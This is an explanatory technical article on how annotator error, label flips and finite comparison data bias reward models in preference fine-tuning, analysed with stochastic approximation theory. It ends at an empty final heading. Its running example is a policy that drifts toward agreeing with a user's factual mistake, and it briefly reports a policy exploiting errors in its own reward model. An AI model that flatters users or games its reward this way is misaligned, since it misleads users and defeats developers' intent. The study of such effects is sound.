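# How reward-model noise moves a language model's behaviour during preference fine-tuning

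## What is preference fine-tuning, and where does noise enter it?

Preference fine-tuning is a late stage in training a language model, after the model has learned to write from a large body of text and to follow instructions from examples. Developers collect comparisons between pairs of responses, fit a second model that predicts which response people prefer, and train the language model to produce responses that the second model scores highly. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The RLHF Book, Nathan Lambert's online textbook, describes its subject matter as style and "subtle human preferences that are hard to quantify". Nobody knows how to write a scoring rule for such preferences, so the score has to come from comparisons.

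A score learned this way contains errors, and the training that uses it adds more randomness. Some of this noise cancels over thousands of updates, and some pushes the language model steadily in one direction. We can tell the two apart with stochastic approximation, the study of procedures that improve an estimate step by step from noisy measurements.

### One pass of the pipeline

Suppose a user writes that Sydney is the capital of Australia and asks for a plan for a weekend in the capital. A language model picks its words partly at random, so it can give different responses to the same prompt. Response A points out that the capital is Canberra, while response B accepts the mistake and plans a cheerful weekend in Sydney. An annotator reads both and picks one. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes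 an interface of this kind at the AI company Anthropic, where crowdworkers chatted with a model, saw two responses at each turn and chose the more helpful and honest one. The workers could also mark how strongly they preferred it. The researchers dropped the comparisons with the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally, so each remaining record held a single bit of information, indicating which response the worker chose.

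The next step turns many such records into a scoring function. The reward model is usually a language model with its last layer swapped for one that outputs a single number, r(x, y), for a prompt x and a response y. Developers fit it with the Bradley-Terry formula, a model of paired comparisons from 1952:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of one point gives 73%, and a gap of two gives 88%. Fitting means adjusting the reward model's parameters to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, or equivalently to minimise the average of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). The formula uses only the gaps between scores, so adding the same constant to every score for a prompt changes nothing. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that when the last layer is linear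 and the features beneath it are fixed, fitting is a logistic regression on the difference between two feature vectors. The formula also allows for some inconsistency, since Bradley-Terry predicts that an annotator will sometimes pick the slightly worse of two close responses.

Then the language model itself goes into training. In this role it is the policy, written π: for each prompt, a probability distribution over responses. The policy produces a response, the reward model scores it, and an update makes that response more or less probable in future. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning*, the textbook's chapter on these methods, reduces the update to a product of two factors. With θ for the policy's parameters and α for the step size, it reads

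θ ← θ + α · A · ∇ log π(y | x)

The gradient ∇ log π(y | x) is the direction in parameter space that makes the response y more probable. The advantage A measures how much better the response did than the policy's average. When A is negative, the step goes in the opposite direction and makes the response less probable.

Run without restraint, this procedure can carry the policy a long way from where it began, towards responses unlike any that the annotators compared. Developers therefore subtract a penalty, and maximise

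average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π_ref is the reference policy, a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log[π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)] over responses that the policy produces. It is zero when the two distributions are the same and grows as the policy concentrates on responses that the reference policy would rarely give. The KL coefficient β sets how strongly the objective penalises this divergence, so a smaller β lets the policy move further from the reference.

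Two algorithms for these updates appear throughout the literature. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) trains an additional network, the value model, to estimate the average it uses to measure advantage. It also clips the change in a response's probability to keep each update small. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) has no value model. It samples a group of responses to the same prompt and computes each one's advantage as the difference between its reward and the group's mean reward, usually divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

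### The policy that training aims for

The penalised objective has an exact solution. For each prompt, the best policy is

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to one. The proof takes a line: substitute π* into the objective and it becomes β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*), whose second term is at its best, zero, when π equals π*. So the optimum keeps the reference policy's distribution and re-weights each response by an exponential of its score.

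Suppose the Sydney prompt has only two possible responses, agreeing with the mistake and correcting it, and the reference policy agrees 20% of the time. If the reward model scores agreement half a point above correction, the optimal policy agrees 40% of the time when β is 0.5 and 97% of the time when β is 0.1. If the reward model scores agreement half a point below correction, the optimal policy agrees 8% of the time when β is 0.5.

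Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) used the same solution to remove the separate reward model in *Direct Preference Optimization*. Solving the formula for the reward gives r(x, y) = β log[π*(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x). The last term is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry gap, leaving a loss that developers can minimise by training the policy directly on the comparisons. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) therefore has the same optimum as the longer pipeline, provided the policy network is flexible enough to represent it. With limited data or a limited network, the two methods can give different results, and Liu and colleagues report that neither has a theoretical advantage in all cases.

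### Six entry points

Noise gets into this pipeline at six places, in the following order.

| Entry point | How it disturbs training | When it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator slips | Someone misreads a response, clicks the wrong button or wavers over a close pair | Before policy training; fixed from then on |
| Real disagreement | Careful annotators want different things, so the label depends on who happened to get the pair | Before policy training; fixed from then on |
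| Finite comparison set | A different sample of prompts and pairs would have produced different scores | Before policy training; fixed from then on |
| Reward model too simple | No setting of its parameters reproduces the preferences, however much data there is | Before policy training; fixed from then on |
| Randomly sampled responses | The update depends on which responses the policy happened to produce | Redrawn at every update |
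| Small batches | The update uses a handful of prompts out of the whole collection | Redrawn at every update |

The sources of noise in the first four rows all contribute to the reward error, which is the reward model's score minus the true reward. The true reward is the score a response would get if developers could measure the intended preferences perfectly. Once fitted, an ordinary reward model is a fixed function, so it gives the same response the same score, with the same error, every time. Any shift a random misclick causes in the fitted scores is therefore a persistent error, which recurs whenever the policy produces that response or a similar one. Fresh noise is error drawn anew each time a response is scored, with mean zero given everything that came before. A conventional reward model adds no fresh noise, but a judge model that writes out a verdict by random sampling does.

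The last two rows describe randomness in the update rather than in the scores. Under suitable conditions on the step size, this randomness averages out. DPO as usually practised trains on a stored set of comparisons without sampling from the policy, so of these two rows only the sixth applies to it.

In some pipelines, the reward model stays fixed only for a limited time. Bai and colleagues refitted their reward models roughly once a week on comparisons that included responses from the latest policies, so chance errors could change from week to week. But the data were only partly renewed, since 96,000 of the 118,000 helpfulness comparisons available for their final models came from the earlier, static collection. Refitting also doesn't correct mistakes that annotators keep making. The crowdworkers in that project often preferred responses containing web addresses that did not work, since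 the researchers did not expect them to check facts.

The same project examined the third row directly. The researchers split their static dataset in half, fitted a reward model to each half, trained policies against one and scored the results with the other. Both halves came from the same pool of workers and the same kinds of prompt, so the reward models differed mainly in the comparisons they were fitted to. Their scores agreed well up to about 150,000 training samples. After that, the reward model used for training gave higher average scores than the other, which suggests that the policy had begun to exploit errors specific to that model's half of the data.

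### How often annotators agree

Two annotators choosing at random would agree on half of all pairs, so 50% is the baseline for agreement rates. In 2022, Bai and colleagues found about 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and their crowdworkers, which they called poor. Most later figures are higher. *TaP* (2025) reports nearly 80% agreement among human annotators on a sample of 300 prompts. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), Lv, Zhou and colleagues had 16 experts with at least a master's degree compare long research reports, with three experts judging each of 5,651 pairs. Any two experts agreed 71.4% of the time, and all three agreed on 57.8% of pairs. In *AttuneBench* (2026), three raters compared responses in emotional conversations. Their mean agreement was 57.6%, and one pair of raters agreed no more often than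 chance.

These rates depend as much on the pairs being compared as on the people judging them. Lv and colleagues deliberately kept the two best reports for each query, which makes them harder to tell apart. Agreement in their data was also higher on law and science than on the arts and daily life.

Disagreement between people also mixes the first two entry points, but asking the same person twice can isolate the first. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) asked ten participants to judge responses to their own queries, then to judge the same pairs again three days later without seeing their earlier answers. They chose the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons. The rate was 74% where they had first called that response much better and 59% where they had called it slightly better. If each person had a settled favourite in each pair and strayed from it independently on each occasion, 68% would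 correspond to straying one time in five. With so small a sample, the true rate could plausibly be ten points higher or lower than 68%. Still, one person's inconsistency here is in the same range as the disagreement between experts found elsewhere.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) measured how much individual annotators' ratings varied within a theme, and found a continuous spread with no separate cluster of bad annotators. The noise therefore doesn't seem to come from a few careless workers whom developers could dismiss.

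In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied real disagreement between annotators in two public datasets. Annotators diverged on 39% of pairs in the first dataset and 24% in the second. The researchers then read samples of these pairs to find the cause. Differences over the right length for an answer contributed to 38% of the sampled disagreements in the first dataset and 44% in the second, and unclear prompts contributed to about a fifth. Errors in the responses, which some annotators may have missed or weighed differently, contributed to only 14% and 24%. These results suggest that most of what a standard pipeline treats as noise was a difference in taste.

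That matters for the fourth entry point, because a single score per response cannot represent differences in taste. Zhang and colleagues found that standard reward models gave two responses similar score gaps whether annotators had agreed or split, even after training on every individual label. RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* adds that preferences over complicated responses can be circular, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A, which no assignment of scores can reproduce. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which presents a family of reward models, concludes that some preferences remain ill-defined even under a structured annotation protocol.

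Replacing human annotators with language models raises agreement considerably. In *TaP*, the models agreed with one another more than 90% of the time, and the paper treats their labels as a reliable reflection of human preferences. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because models that shared a bias would also agree. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, a language model acting as judge matched participants' clear preferences only 59.6% of the time, and it chose responses that drew on the user's personal history much more often than the users did. Labels like these vary less at random, but their error is in the same direction on every pair.

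### Drift, jitter and value drift

A trait is a measurable property of responses, such as whether they go along with a user's mistake. Suppose developers write 1,000 prompts containing mistakes like the earlier user's belief that Sydney is the capital, give them to the policy after every hundred updates, and record how often it goes along with the user. The rate starts at 20%, and the next three readings are 22%, 19% and 23%.

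Some of that movement is measurement error, because with 1,000 prompts even a policy that never changed would give readings that varied by about a point. The rest is change in the policy itself, which has two components, jitter and drift. If ten runs share a reward model and a starting point and differ only in their random draws of prompts and responses, jitter is the scatter between runs that those draws produce. Drift is movement in a consistent direction, caused by the expected update, and to a first approximation it is the path that the average of the ten runs follows. If the reward model scores agreement half a point above correction, as in the two-response example with β = 0.5, all ten runs climb towards 40%, though jitter makes each path uneven. Averaging more runs would smooth the measured climb but wouldn't stop it, because all the runs use the same reward model.

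Drift is not always bad. If the true reward for correction is half a point higher than for agreement, training on the true reward would also have produced drift, lowering the agreement rate from 20% to 8%, as the developers hoped. The rise to 40% is value drift, meaning drift in a value-related trait (here, honesty towards a mistaken user) that the true reward would not have produced. The ten runs are enough to establish that the rate is drifting. Calling it value drift also requires judging where the true reward would have led, which cannot be determined from measurements of the policy alone.

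## What does the theory of stochastic approximation say about noise and step size?

Repeating a training run ten times separates drift from jitter, but only after all ten runs have finished. Stochastic approximation theory predicts both from the update rule. It began in 1951, when the statisticians Herbert Robbins and Sutton Monro published a method for finding where an unknown function equals a chosen value, given only noisy measurements of the function.

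Suppose an examiner wants to find the difficulty at which a pupil gets half of all questions right. One answer reveals very little about the pupil's success rate, but the examiner can make the next question harder after each right answer and easier after each wrong one, by smaller amounts as the session goes on. The average adjustment is upward below the target difficulty, downward above it, and zero at the target. The adjustments therefore lead to the target even though the examiner never measures a success rate.

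Preference fine-tuning has the same structure. With θ(n) for the policy's parameters after n updates, the recursion is

θ(n+1) = θ(n) + α(n)[h(θ(n)) + b(n) + M(n+1)]

The step size α(n) may change during the run. The function h is the mean field, which gives the average update as a function of the parameters. Here it is the average update that training on the true reward would make, including the KL penalty. The bias b(n) is what reward error and other systematic faults add to that average, so the run's actual mean field is h + b. M(n+1) is the random remainder, called martingale-difference noise, whose mean is zero given everything that happened up to step n. Its values need not be independent across steps, and their size can depend on the current parameters and on the past.

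In the plain policy update of the previous section, M includes the random choice of prompts and responses and any fresh noise in the scores. Persistent error in the scores goes into b, even if it began as a random misclick.

Bias can come from the training software as well as from reward error. Large training systems often generate responses with one program and compute updates with another, and small numerical differences make the two assign different probabilities to the same response. Li and Liu (2025) show that this mismatch adds bias and variance to the update, regardless of where the reward comes from. PPO's usual correction works token by token (a token is a word or part of one) and leaves a bias whose bound grows with the square of the response's length. Correcting for the whole response at once removes the bias, but the variance can then grow exponentially with length.

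### Two conditions on the step size

The classical theory asks for steps that shrink, at a rate that satisfies two conditions:

Σ α(n) = ∞ and Σ α(n)² < ∞

The first condition lets the parameters reach the target from any starting point. Suppose α(n) = 1/n² and each update has size at most one before it is multiplied by the step size. The step sizes add up to about 1.64, so the parameters can never reach a target two units away.

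The second condition limits the noise. A random push with variance one, scaled by the step size α, adds α² to the variance of the parameters, and the variances of uncorrelated pushes add up. If the sum of the squared step sizes is finite, the total variance added after step n shrinks towards zero as n grows, and the parameters can settle.

Steps of 1/n satisfy both conditions. When estimating an unknown mean from a stream of measurements X, the update θ ← θ + (X − θ)/n keeps θ equal to the ordinary average of all measurements so far.

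Robbins and Monro proved convergence in mean square, and Julius Blum strengthened this to convergence with probability one in 1954. *Stochastic Approximation Beyond Gradient for Signal Processing and Machine Learning* (Dieuleveut, Fort and colleagues, 2023) describes the two conditions as a trade-off between the large steps needed for the average motion and the small steps needed to limit the noise. The second condition is stricter than necessary. For steps of the form n^(−ρ), it requires ρ to be above ½, but *The case for and against fixed step-size* (Lauand, Kontoyiannis and Meyn, 2023) cites a proof that any ρ above 0 and up to 1 is sufficient under mild assumptions.

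### The differential equation behind the updates

With no bias, and with the noise removed, the recursion becomes θ ← θ + αh(θ). This is Euler's method, the simplest way to solve the differential equation

dθ/dt = h(θ)

on a computer. It moves a short distance along the current slope, works out the slope again, and repeats. Each update advances time by α, so n updates at a constant step size take the solution to time αn. The ODE method, named after ordinary differential equations, studies the noisy recursion by comparing it with this smooth curve.

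The comparison works because consistent pushes and random pushes add up at different rates. One unit of time contains 1/α updates. If h is roughly constant over that time, its contributions add up to α · h · (1/α) = h. Independent random pushes of size α partly cancel, so their total is about α · √(1/α) = √α. At α = 0.01, 100 updates produce a consistent movement of h and a random movement of about 0.1. At α = 0.0001, the same consistent movement takes 10,000 updates, and the random movement falls to about 0.01.

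A bias b accumulates as h does, so smaller steps bring the parameters closer to the solution of dθ/dt = h(θ) + b, which differs from the solution without b. Drift is movement along this biased curve, and jitter is the scatter around it.

*Computing the Bias of Constant-step Stochastic Approximation with Markovian Noise* (Allmeier and Gast, 2024) bounds the average gap between the noisy updates and the solution of the differential equation. The bound applies to any sufficiently smooth function of the parameters, which could be the rate at which a policy agrees with mistaken users. At every step n, the function's average over runs differs from its value on the solution by at most a constant times the step size α. The proof requires the differential equation to have a single resting point that attracts every path exponentially fast. Without one, the constant would generally grow exponentially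 with n, because the equation can amplify small displacements. Extensions of the ODE method cover two-timescale procedures, in which one set of parameters changes much more slowly than another.

### How far a bias moves the resting point

Let θ* be the point where h is zero, so that training on the true reward would come to rest there. Add a constant bias b, and the new resting point is wherever h(θ) + b = 0. Near θ* the mean field is approximately H(θ − θ*), where H is its slope at θ*, a matrix of derivatives when there are many parameters. Solving for the new resting point gives

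θ − θ* ≈ −H⁻¹b

In one dimension, H is negative at a stable resting point, so the shift is in the direction of the bias. The shift is larger when the pull back towards θ* is weaker.

The step size α does not affect where the shifted point lies. It multiplies the whole bracket in the recursion, and a bracket that averages zero still does so when multiplied by any α. A step size that shrinks according to both Robbins-Monro conditions makes the procedure converge, but still to the shifted point. Dieuleveut and colleagues note that mathematicians have studied the long-run behaviour of procedures with a permanent bias much less than that of procedures whose bias fades.

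The Sydney example from the previous section fits this formula exactly. Let p be the probability that the policy agrees with the user's mistake, and let θ be its log-odds, log[p/(1 − p)]. The faulty reward model overrated agreement by one point relative to correction. The bias in θ is p(1 − p), and the slope of the mean field at the resting point is −βp(1 − p). Dividing the bias by the size of the slope gives a shift of 1/β, which is 2 when β is 0.5. Adding 2 to the log-odds raises the agreement rate from 8% to 40%, the two optima calculated earlier.

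### What a constant step size leaves behind

If the step size stays constant, the parameters never stop moving. The simplest case has one parameter, a pull towards zero of strength one, a constant bias, and independent noise ξ with mean zero and variance one:

θ ← θ − α(θ − b) + αξ

Here h(θ) = −θ and H = −1, so the formula above predicts a shift of b. Averaging both sides of the update shows that each step multiplies the mean's distance from b by 1 − α, so the mean settles at b. The variance v follows v ← (1 − α)²v + α², because the pull shrinks the existing scatter and the noise adds more. These effects balance at v = α/(2 − α), which is about α/2 when α is small.

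The table uses b = 0.2. The last two columns show results for the update without the pull, θ ← θ + αb + αξ, starting from zero.

| Step size α | Long-run mean, with pull | Long-run standard deviation, with pull | Mean after 10,000 steps, no pull | Standard deviation after 10,000 steps, no pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.071 | 20 | 1 |
| 0.005 | 0.2 | 0.050 | 10 | 0.5 |

With the pull in place, halving the step size reduces the jitter by a factor of √2 but does not change the mean. This makes the bias easier to see, since a shift of 0.2 is 2.8 standard deviations at the larger step size and 4 at the smaller.

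Without the pull, the standard deviation is α√n and grows for as long as training continues. At α = 0.01 it reaches 1 after 10,000 steps, fourteen times its level with the pull. Jitter therefore stays bounded only where there is a pull, such as the KL penalty in preference fine-tuning. Developers choose the strength of that penalty, β, and weakening the pull increases drift more than jitter. If the pull in the example has strength 0.1 instead of 1, then at α = 0.01 the shift grows tenfold, from 0.2 to 2, while the standard deviation grows only about threefold, from 0.071 to 0.22.

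*Bridging the Gap between Constant Step Size Stochastic Gradient Descent and Markov Chains* (Dieuleveut, Durmus and Bach, 2017) proves the general version for strongly convex functions, which curve upwards like a bowl in every direction. With independent noise and a small enough constant step α, the influence of the starting point decays exponentially fast, and the iterates settle into a fixed distribution whose spread is of order √α. The centre of that distribution differs from the bottom of the bowl by an amount of order α, even though the measurements are unbiased. This offset vanishes only for a quadratic bowl, where the pull towards the bottom is exactly proportional to the distance from it.

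The offset arises when the pull is stronger on one side of its zero than on the other. For example, the pull of θ in the example above can be replaced by e^θ − 1, with b set to zero. This pull also vanishes at zero but is stronger above zero than below it. Once the distribution has settled, the average update must be zero, so the average of e^θ must be one. Because e^θ curves upwards, the average of a fluctuating θ must then lie below zero by about half its variance, which makes the offset about −α/4. At α = 0.01 the offset is −0.0025, nearly thirty times smaller than the jitter, and halving the step size halves it. Averaging the iterates of one long run would remove the jitter but not the offset.

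### Noise with a memory

So far the noise has had mean zero given the past, but training can break that condition. If the data are ordered by topic, consecutive batches of prompts resemble each other. PPO also commonly makes several updates from the same batch of responses, so the noise in that batch affects all of them. The usual model is Markovian noise, in which a hidden state, such as the current topic, changes at random but depends on its previous value.

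The effect on jitter depends on whether successive pushes reinforce or cancel each other. Lauand and colleagues show that the spread depends on the long-run covariance of the noise, which is the variance of a single push plus twice the sum of its covariances with all later pushes. In the scalar example with α = 0.01, independent noise gave a standard deviation of 0.071. If each push instead has a correlation of 0.9 with the next, and the correlation fades geometrically after that, the standard deviation rises to 0.30, even though the variance of each push is unchanged. In what the paper calls zig-zag noise, each push is the difference between two successive random draws, divided by √2 to keep its variance at one. Each push then partly cancels the one before, and the standard deviation falls to 0.007.

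In all three cases the mean stays at 0.2, because the noise adds to the update in the same way whatever the value of θ. Memory in the noise begins to move the mean when the noise also affects the strength of the pull. Suppose that batches come from two topics. The first pushes θ up by one unit and pulls it towards zero with strength 0.5. The second pushes θ down by one unit and pulls it towards zero with strength 1.5. The average push is zero and the average pull strength is one, so the resting point is zero. If a coin toss picks the topic of each batch, the long-run mean is also exactly zero.

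Suppose instead that each batch has a 95% chance of keeping the previous batch's topic. θ climbs during a long run of the first topic, when the pull against it is weak, and falls during a run of the second, when a strong pull limits the fall. The long-run mean is now about 0.04 at α = 0.01 and about 0.02 at α = 0.005. Huo, Chen and Xie (2022), in *Bias and Extrapolation in Markovian Linear Stochastic Approximation with Constant Stepsizes*, proved that for linear updates in general, correlated data produce an offset proportional to α, while independent data produce none. The offset tends to be larger the more slowly the correlation fades.

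When the pull is curved and the data are correlated, their effects on the offset don't simply add. *The Collusion of Memory and Nonlinearity in Stochastic Approximation With Constant Stepsize* (Huo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) splits the offset into the step size α times the sum of three terms: one for memory (the correlation in the data), one for curvature, and a third that appears only when both are present. Measuring the first two in separate experiments and adding them would therefore leave out the third.

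Lauand and colleagues argue that a constant step size may be the better choice in optimisation, where the designer can often choose the noise. They prefer shrinking steps in reinforcement learning, where the noise is typically correlated over time and interacts with the parameters. Shrinking the step size α eliminates every offset in this part of the theory, because each is proportional to α, but it does not reduce the shift caused by a persistent reward error.

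### What transfers poorly to language models

Most of the results above describe a procedure's long-run behaviour, but preference fine-tuning usually stops long before reaching it. In the scalar example with α = 0.01, a run that starts at zero and stops after 50 updates has a mean of 0.08, which is 40% of the way to its resting point, and a standard deviation of 0.056, which is 80% of the long-run value.

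Early in a run the pull has had little effect, so after n updates with step size α, drift is about αbn and jitter is about α√n. Their ratio is b√n, which doesn't depend on the step size. With b = 0.2, drift equals jitter after 25 updates. Halving the step size for the same number of updates halves both. If developers also double the number of updates, drift returns to its original size, but jitter is only 71% of its original size. In short runs, then, a smaller step size reduces jitter without reducing drift only if developers add updates to compensate.

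A typical learning-rate schedule increases the step size briefly, then lowers it towards zero over a fixed number of updates. The Robbins-Monro conditions concern infinite sequences, so they can't be used to judge such a schedule. The two sums still matter, because without a pull the drift is b · Σα(n) and the jitter is the square root of Σα(n)². Compared with a constant step size over the same number of updates, lowering the step size linearly to zero halves the first sum and cuts the second to a third, which makes jitter about 15% larger relative to drift. Decay helps when a pull is strong enough to shrink the scatter from earlier updates while the later, smaller steps add little.

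Adam, the optimiser that developers use most often, divides each parameter's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's typical size. If these estimates were constant, they would only give each parameter its own step size and leave the resting point unchanged. But they come from the same noisy gradients, so noise affects the mean field as well as the scatter around it. When a parameter's gradient is mostly noise, Adam scales that noise to about the same size however large it was. Halving the noise with a larger batch therefore leaves the jitter per update nearly the same and roughly doubles the drift, whereas under the plain recursion it would halve the jitter and leave the drift unchanged.

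The objective is not convex either. In *An Analysis of Constant Step Size SGD in the Non-convex Regime*, Yu, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2020) study functions that rise steeply far from the origin but can have any shape in the middle. One example is x² + 10 sin x, which has a deep valley near −1.3 and a shallower one near 3.8. They prove that the iterates quickly reach a region containing all the valleys and ridges, but their bound on the remaining error doesn't shrink with the step size. In principle, a long enough run visits both valleys, and its position stops depending on where it started. With small steps, though, crossing between valleys can take longer than any practical run. Two runs that differ only in their random draws may then settle in different valleys and stay there.

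Under stronger assumptions, the step size α again controls the error. If the loss has a single minimum and grows at least quadratically around it, Yu and colleagues bound the average distance from the minimum by a term of order √α. If instead the slope is steep wherever the loss is above its minimum, so that every point with zero slope is a global minimum, the excess loss can be of order α. Either condition seems very hard to check for a network with billions of parameters. PPO's clipping also makes the update non-differentiable in places, and for non-differentiable functions Allmeier and Gast expect an offset of order √α instead of α.

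One piece of the theory needs none of these assumptions. With plain updates and a constant step size, adding up the recursion over N steps gives

θ(N) − θ(0) = α · [Σ h(θ(n)) + Σ b(n) + Σ M(n+1)]

This holds for any objective and any N, whether or not the run converges. The total contribution of martingale-difference noise with bounded variance typically grows no faster than √N, while that of a bias that keeps its direction grows like N until the mean field changes enough to oppose it. Lauand and colleagues use the same sum to show that, when the noise doesn't depend on the parameters, the average of the mean field along a long run tends to zero even if there are many resting points. In a biased run the mean field is h + b, so the average of h tends to −b.

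## How do noisy labels become errors in the reward model?

The bias b in that sum comes partly from reward error, much of which starts in the labels. The simplest label noise is a random flip, in which the wrong response is labelled the winner with probability ε, regardless of what the two responses contain. A flip rate of 0.2 is plausible for human annotators, since it fits the repeated judgments in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*.

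### Random flips shrink the reward gaps

Suppose annotators who never slipped would prefer response y₁ to y₂ with probability p. The record can name y₁ as the winner in two ways. Either the annotator prefers y₁ and the label survives, which has probability (1 − ε)p, or the annotator prefers y₂ and the label flips, which has probability ε(1 − p). The sum is the probability q that the record names y₁:

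q = ε + (1 − 2ε)p

Flipping 20% of labels therefore has the same effect as replacing 40% of them with coin tosses.

The reward model learns only from the recorded labels, so given enough comparisons of this pair, its score gap settles at log[q/(1 − q)], the value that reproduces q. At ε = 0.2, a true gap of 1 gives a p of 73.1%, a q of 63.9% and a fitted gap of 0.57. A true gap of 2 gives a p of 88.1%, a q of 72.8% and a fitted gap of 0.99.

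| True gap | Fitted gap, 10% flips | Fitted gap, 20% flips | Fitted gap, 30% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 1.42 | 0.99 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 2.05 | 1.32 | 0.81 |
| No limit | 2.20 | 1.39 | 0.85 |

As long as ε is below one half, q is above 50% whenever p is, so the responses in each pair keep their order. The bottom row shows the ceiling, log[(1 − ε)/ε], which exists because the better response is labelled the winner at most 1 − ε of the time, however much better it is.

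Label flips shrink large score gaps proportionally more than small ones. At 20% flips, a gap of 1 keeps 57% of its size and a gap of 4 keeps only 33%. If every gap shrank by the same factor, only the units of the reward would change, and policy training would behave as if β were larger. Uneven shrinkage makes the gaps inconsistent with each other. Take three responses A, B and C with true scores 2, 1 and 0. The labels imply that A leads B by 0.57 and B leads C by 0.57, so A should lead C by 1.14, but the labels imply a lead of 0.99. The Bradley-Terry formula is therefore misspecified, meaning that no setting of the scores reproduces the data, even with unlimited labels. The fitted scores are a compromise that depends on which pairs the annotators compared.

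| Pairs compared | Fitted A − B | Fitted B − C | Fitted A − C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A with B, B with C | 0.57 | 0.57 | 1.14 |
| All three pairs, equally often | 0.52 | 0.52 | 1.04 |
| A with B, A with C | 0.57 | 0.42 | 0.99 |

In the last row, two equal steps in quality have become unequal. The compromise can also reverse the order of responses that nobody compared directly. Suppose response X is 3 points better than a poor response D, and annotators compare the two directly. Response Y is 2.8 points better than D, but annotators never compare those two. Instead, they compare Y with a middling response M, and M with D, and each of these pairs differs by 1.4 points. With 20% of labels flipped, the reward model scores X 1.22 points above D and Y 1.52 points above D, so it wrongly ranks Y above X.

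Many datasets have only one pair per prompt and so contain no such triangles, but the same problem arises through features that prompts share. A reward model might learn the value of accuracy from one group of prompts and the value of brevity from another, and must add the two when a response is both accurate and brief. Flips shrink the large combined gaps more than the small separate ones, so the weights the model learns depend on how often each combination appeared. Developers who know ε can avoid this distortion by fitting ε + (1 − 2ε)σ(gap) to the labels instead of σ(gap).

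### Accuracy holds up better than confidence

The usual test of a reward model is its accuracy, the share of held-out pairs in which it scores the preferred response higher. Because label flips don't change which response in a pair scores higher, accuracy should fall slowly while the gaps between scores collapse. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, tested this by flipping growing shares of the labels in four public preference datasets and training reward models of 350 million to 7 billion parameters on each.

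With 30% of the labels flipped, 13 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset kept more than 90% of their peak accuracy, but the worst kept only 79%. The paper still describes performance as unaffected until 30–40% of the labels are wrong. Percentages of peak accuracy also understate the damage, because guessing already scores 50%. For a reward model whose peak is 75%, keeping 95% of it means an accuracy of 71%, and keeping 79% means 59%, which is closer to guessing than to the peak.

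As the flip rate rose, the predicted probability that the better response would win moved towards 50% for every dataset and model size. This happened at lower flip rates for HH-RLHF, the public release of the comparisons that Bai and colleagues collected at Anthropic. Shen and colleagues suspect that those labels were noisier to begin with. The formula for q supports their explanation, because added flips compound with existing ones. If a dataset already has a flip rate ε₀ and researchers add flips at rate ε₁, the factor multiplying p becomes (1 − 2ε₀)(1 − 2ε₁). For example, adding 30% flips to labels that are already 20% wrong brings the total rate to 38%.

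In one of their results, flipping labels improved calibration. For a model trained on the UltraFeedback dataset, expected calibration error, the average distance between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies, fell from 0.183 without added flips to 0.086 with 30% flips. The most likely explanation is that the original model was overconfident on the test pairs and the flips happened to make its predictions less confident. A reward model that always predicted 50% would have a calibration error of zero on this measure, even though it would be useless for training.

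Flips also make each label less informative. For a close pair, a label carries (1 − 2ε)² as much information about the gap as a clean one, which is 36% at a flip rate of 0.2 and 16% at 0.3. So 100,000 comparisons with 30% flips estimate a small gap about as precisely as 16,000 clean ones. Preference datasets are often large enough for this loss to matter little. Shen and colleagues found that 10–25% of HH-RLHF was enough to reach 95% of the accuracy that the whole dataset gave. Since 16% falls within that range, reward models trained on HH-RLHF with 30% flips should have kept about 95% of their accuracy, but they kept between 79% and 93%. Lost information therefore can't explain the whole shortfall, and networks may also be memorising individual wrong labels.

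### Chance error that never averages out

Even without flips, a limited number of comparisons leaves an error. In the Sydney example, correcting the user is truly half a point better than agreeing, so annotators prefer the correction 62% of the time. If the reward model estimates this one gap from n comparisons, the standard error of its estimate is about

1/√(n · p(1 − p))

which is 0.21 for 100 comparisons and 0.02 for 10,000. With only 25 comparisons, chance gives agreement the majority in about one dataset in ten.

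Suppose 14 of the 25 labels favour agreement. The fitted gap is log(14/11), which puts agreement 0.24 ahead of correction when it should be 0.5 behind, so the reward model overrates agreement by 0.74 relative to correction. This error came from chance, not biased labellers, and another 25 comparisons would probably have favoured correction. But the developers then freeze the reward model and train the policy with it, so the same 0.74 error recurs each time the policy agrees with a user about Sydney.

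In stochastic approximation terms, the error belongs in the bias term b, not the noise term M, because the developers collected the labels before the first policy update. The error averages close to zero over all the datasets they might have collected, but its mean is 0.74 given the dataset they did collect. If a judge model instead drew a fresh error of typical size 0.74 at every scoring, the average error over 10,000 scorings would typically be below 0.01.

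More policy updates average out noise that is drawn anew at each update, but only more comparisons reduce the reward error left by chance in the labels. A developer who trains the policy for ten times as long, or with a tenth of the step size, still relies on the same 25 labels. If ten teams each collected their own comparisons, their reward errors would scatter in both directions and largely cancel across teams, but each team would still train against the error in its own reward model.

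In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) simulated how errors in a single set of reward estimates can affect a policy. They gave three responses fixed true rewards, then drew 1,000 sets of estimated rewards whose errors had mean zero, with the largest error on the worst response. They computed a policy from each set. In 39% of the draws, the policy earned less true reward than picking among the three responses at random.

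### How large the error is in practice

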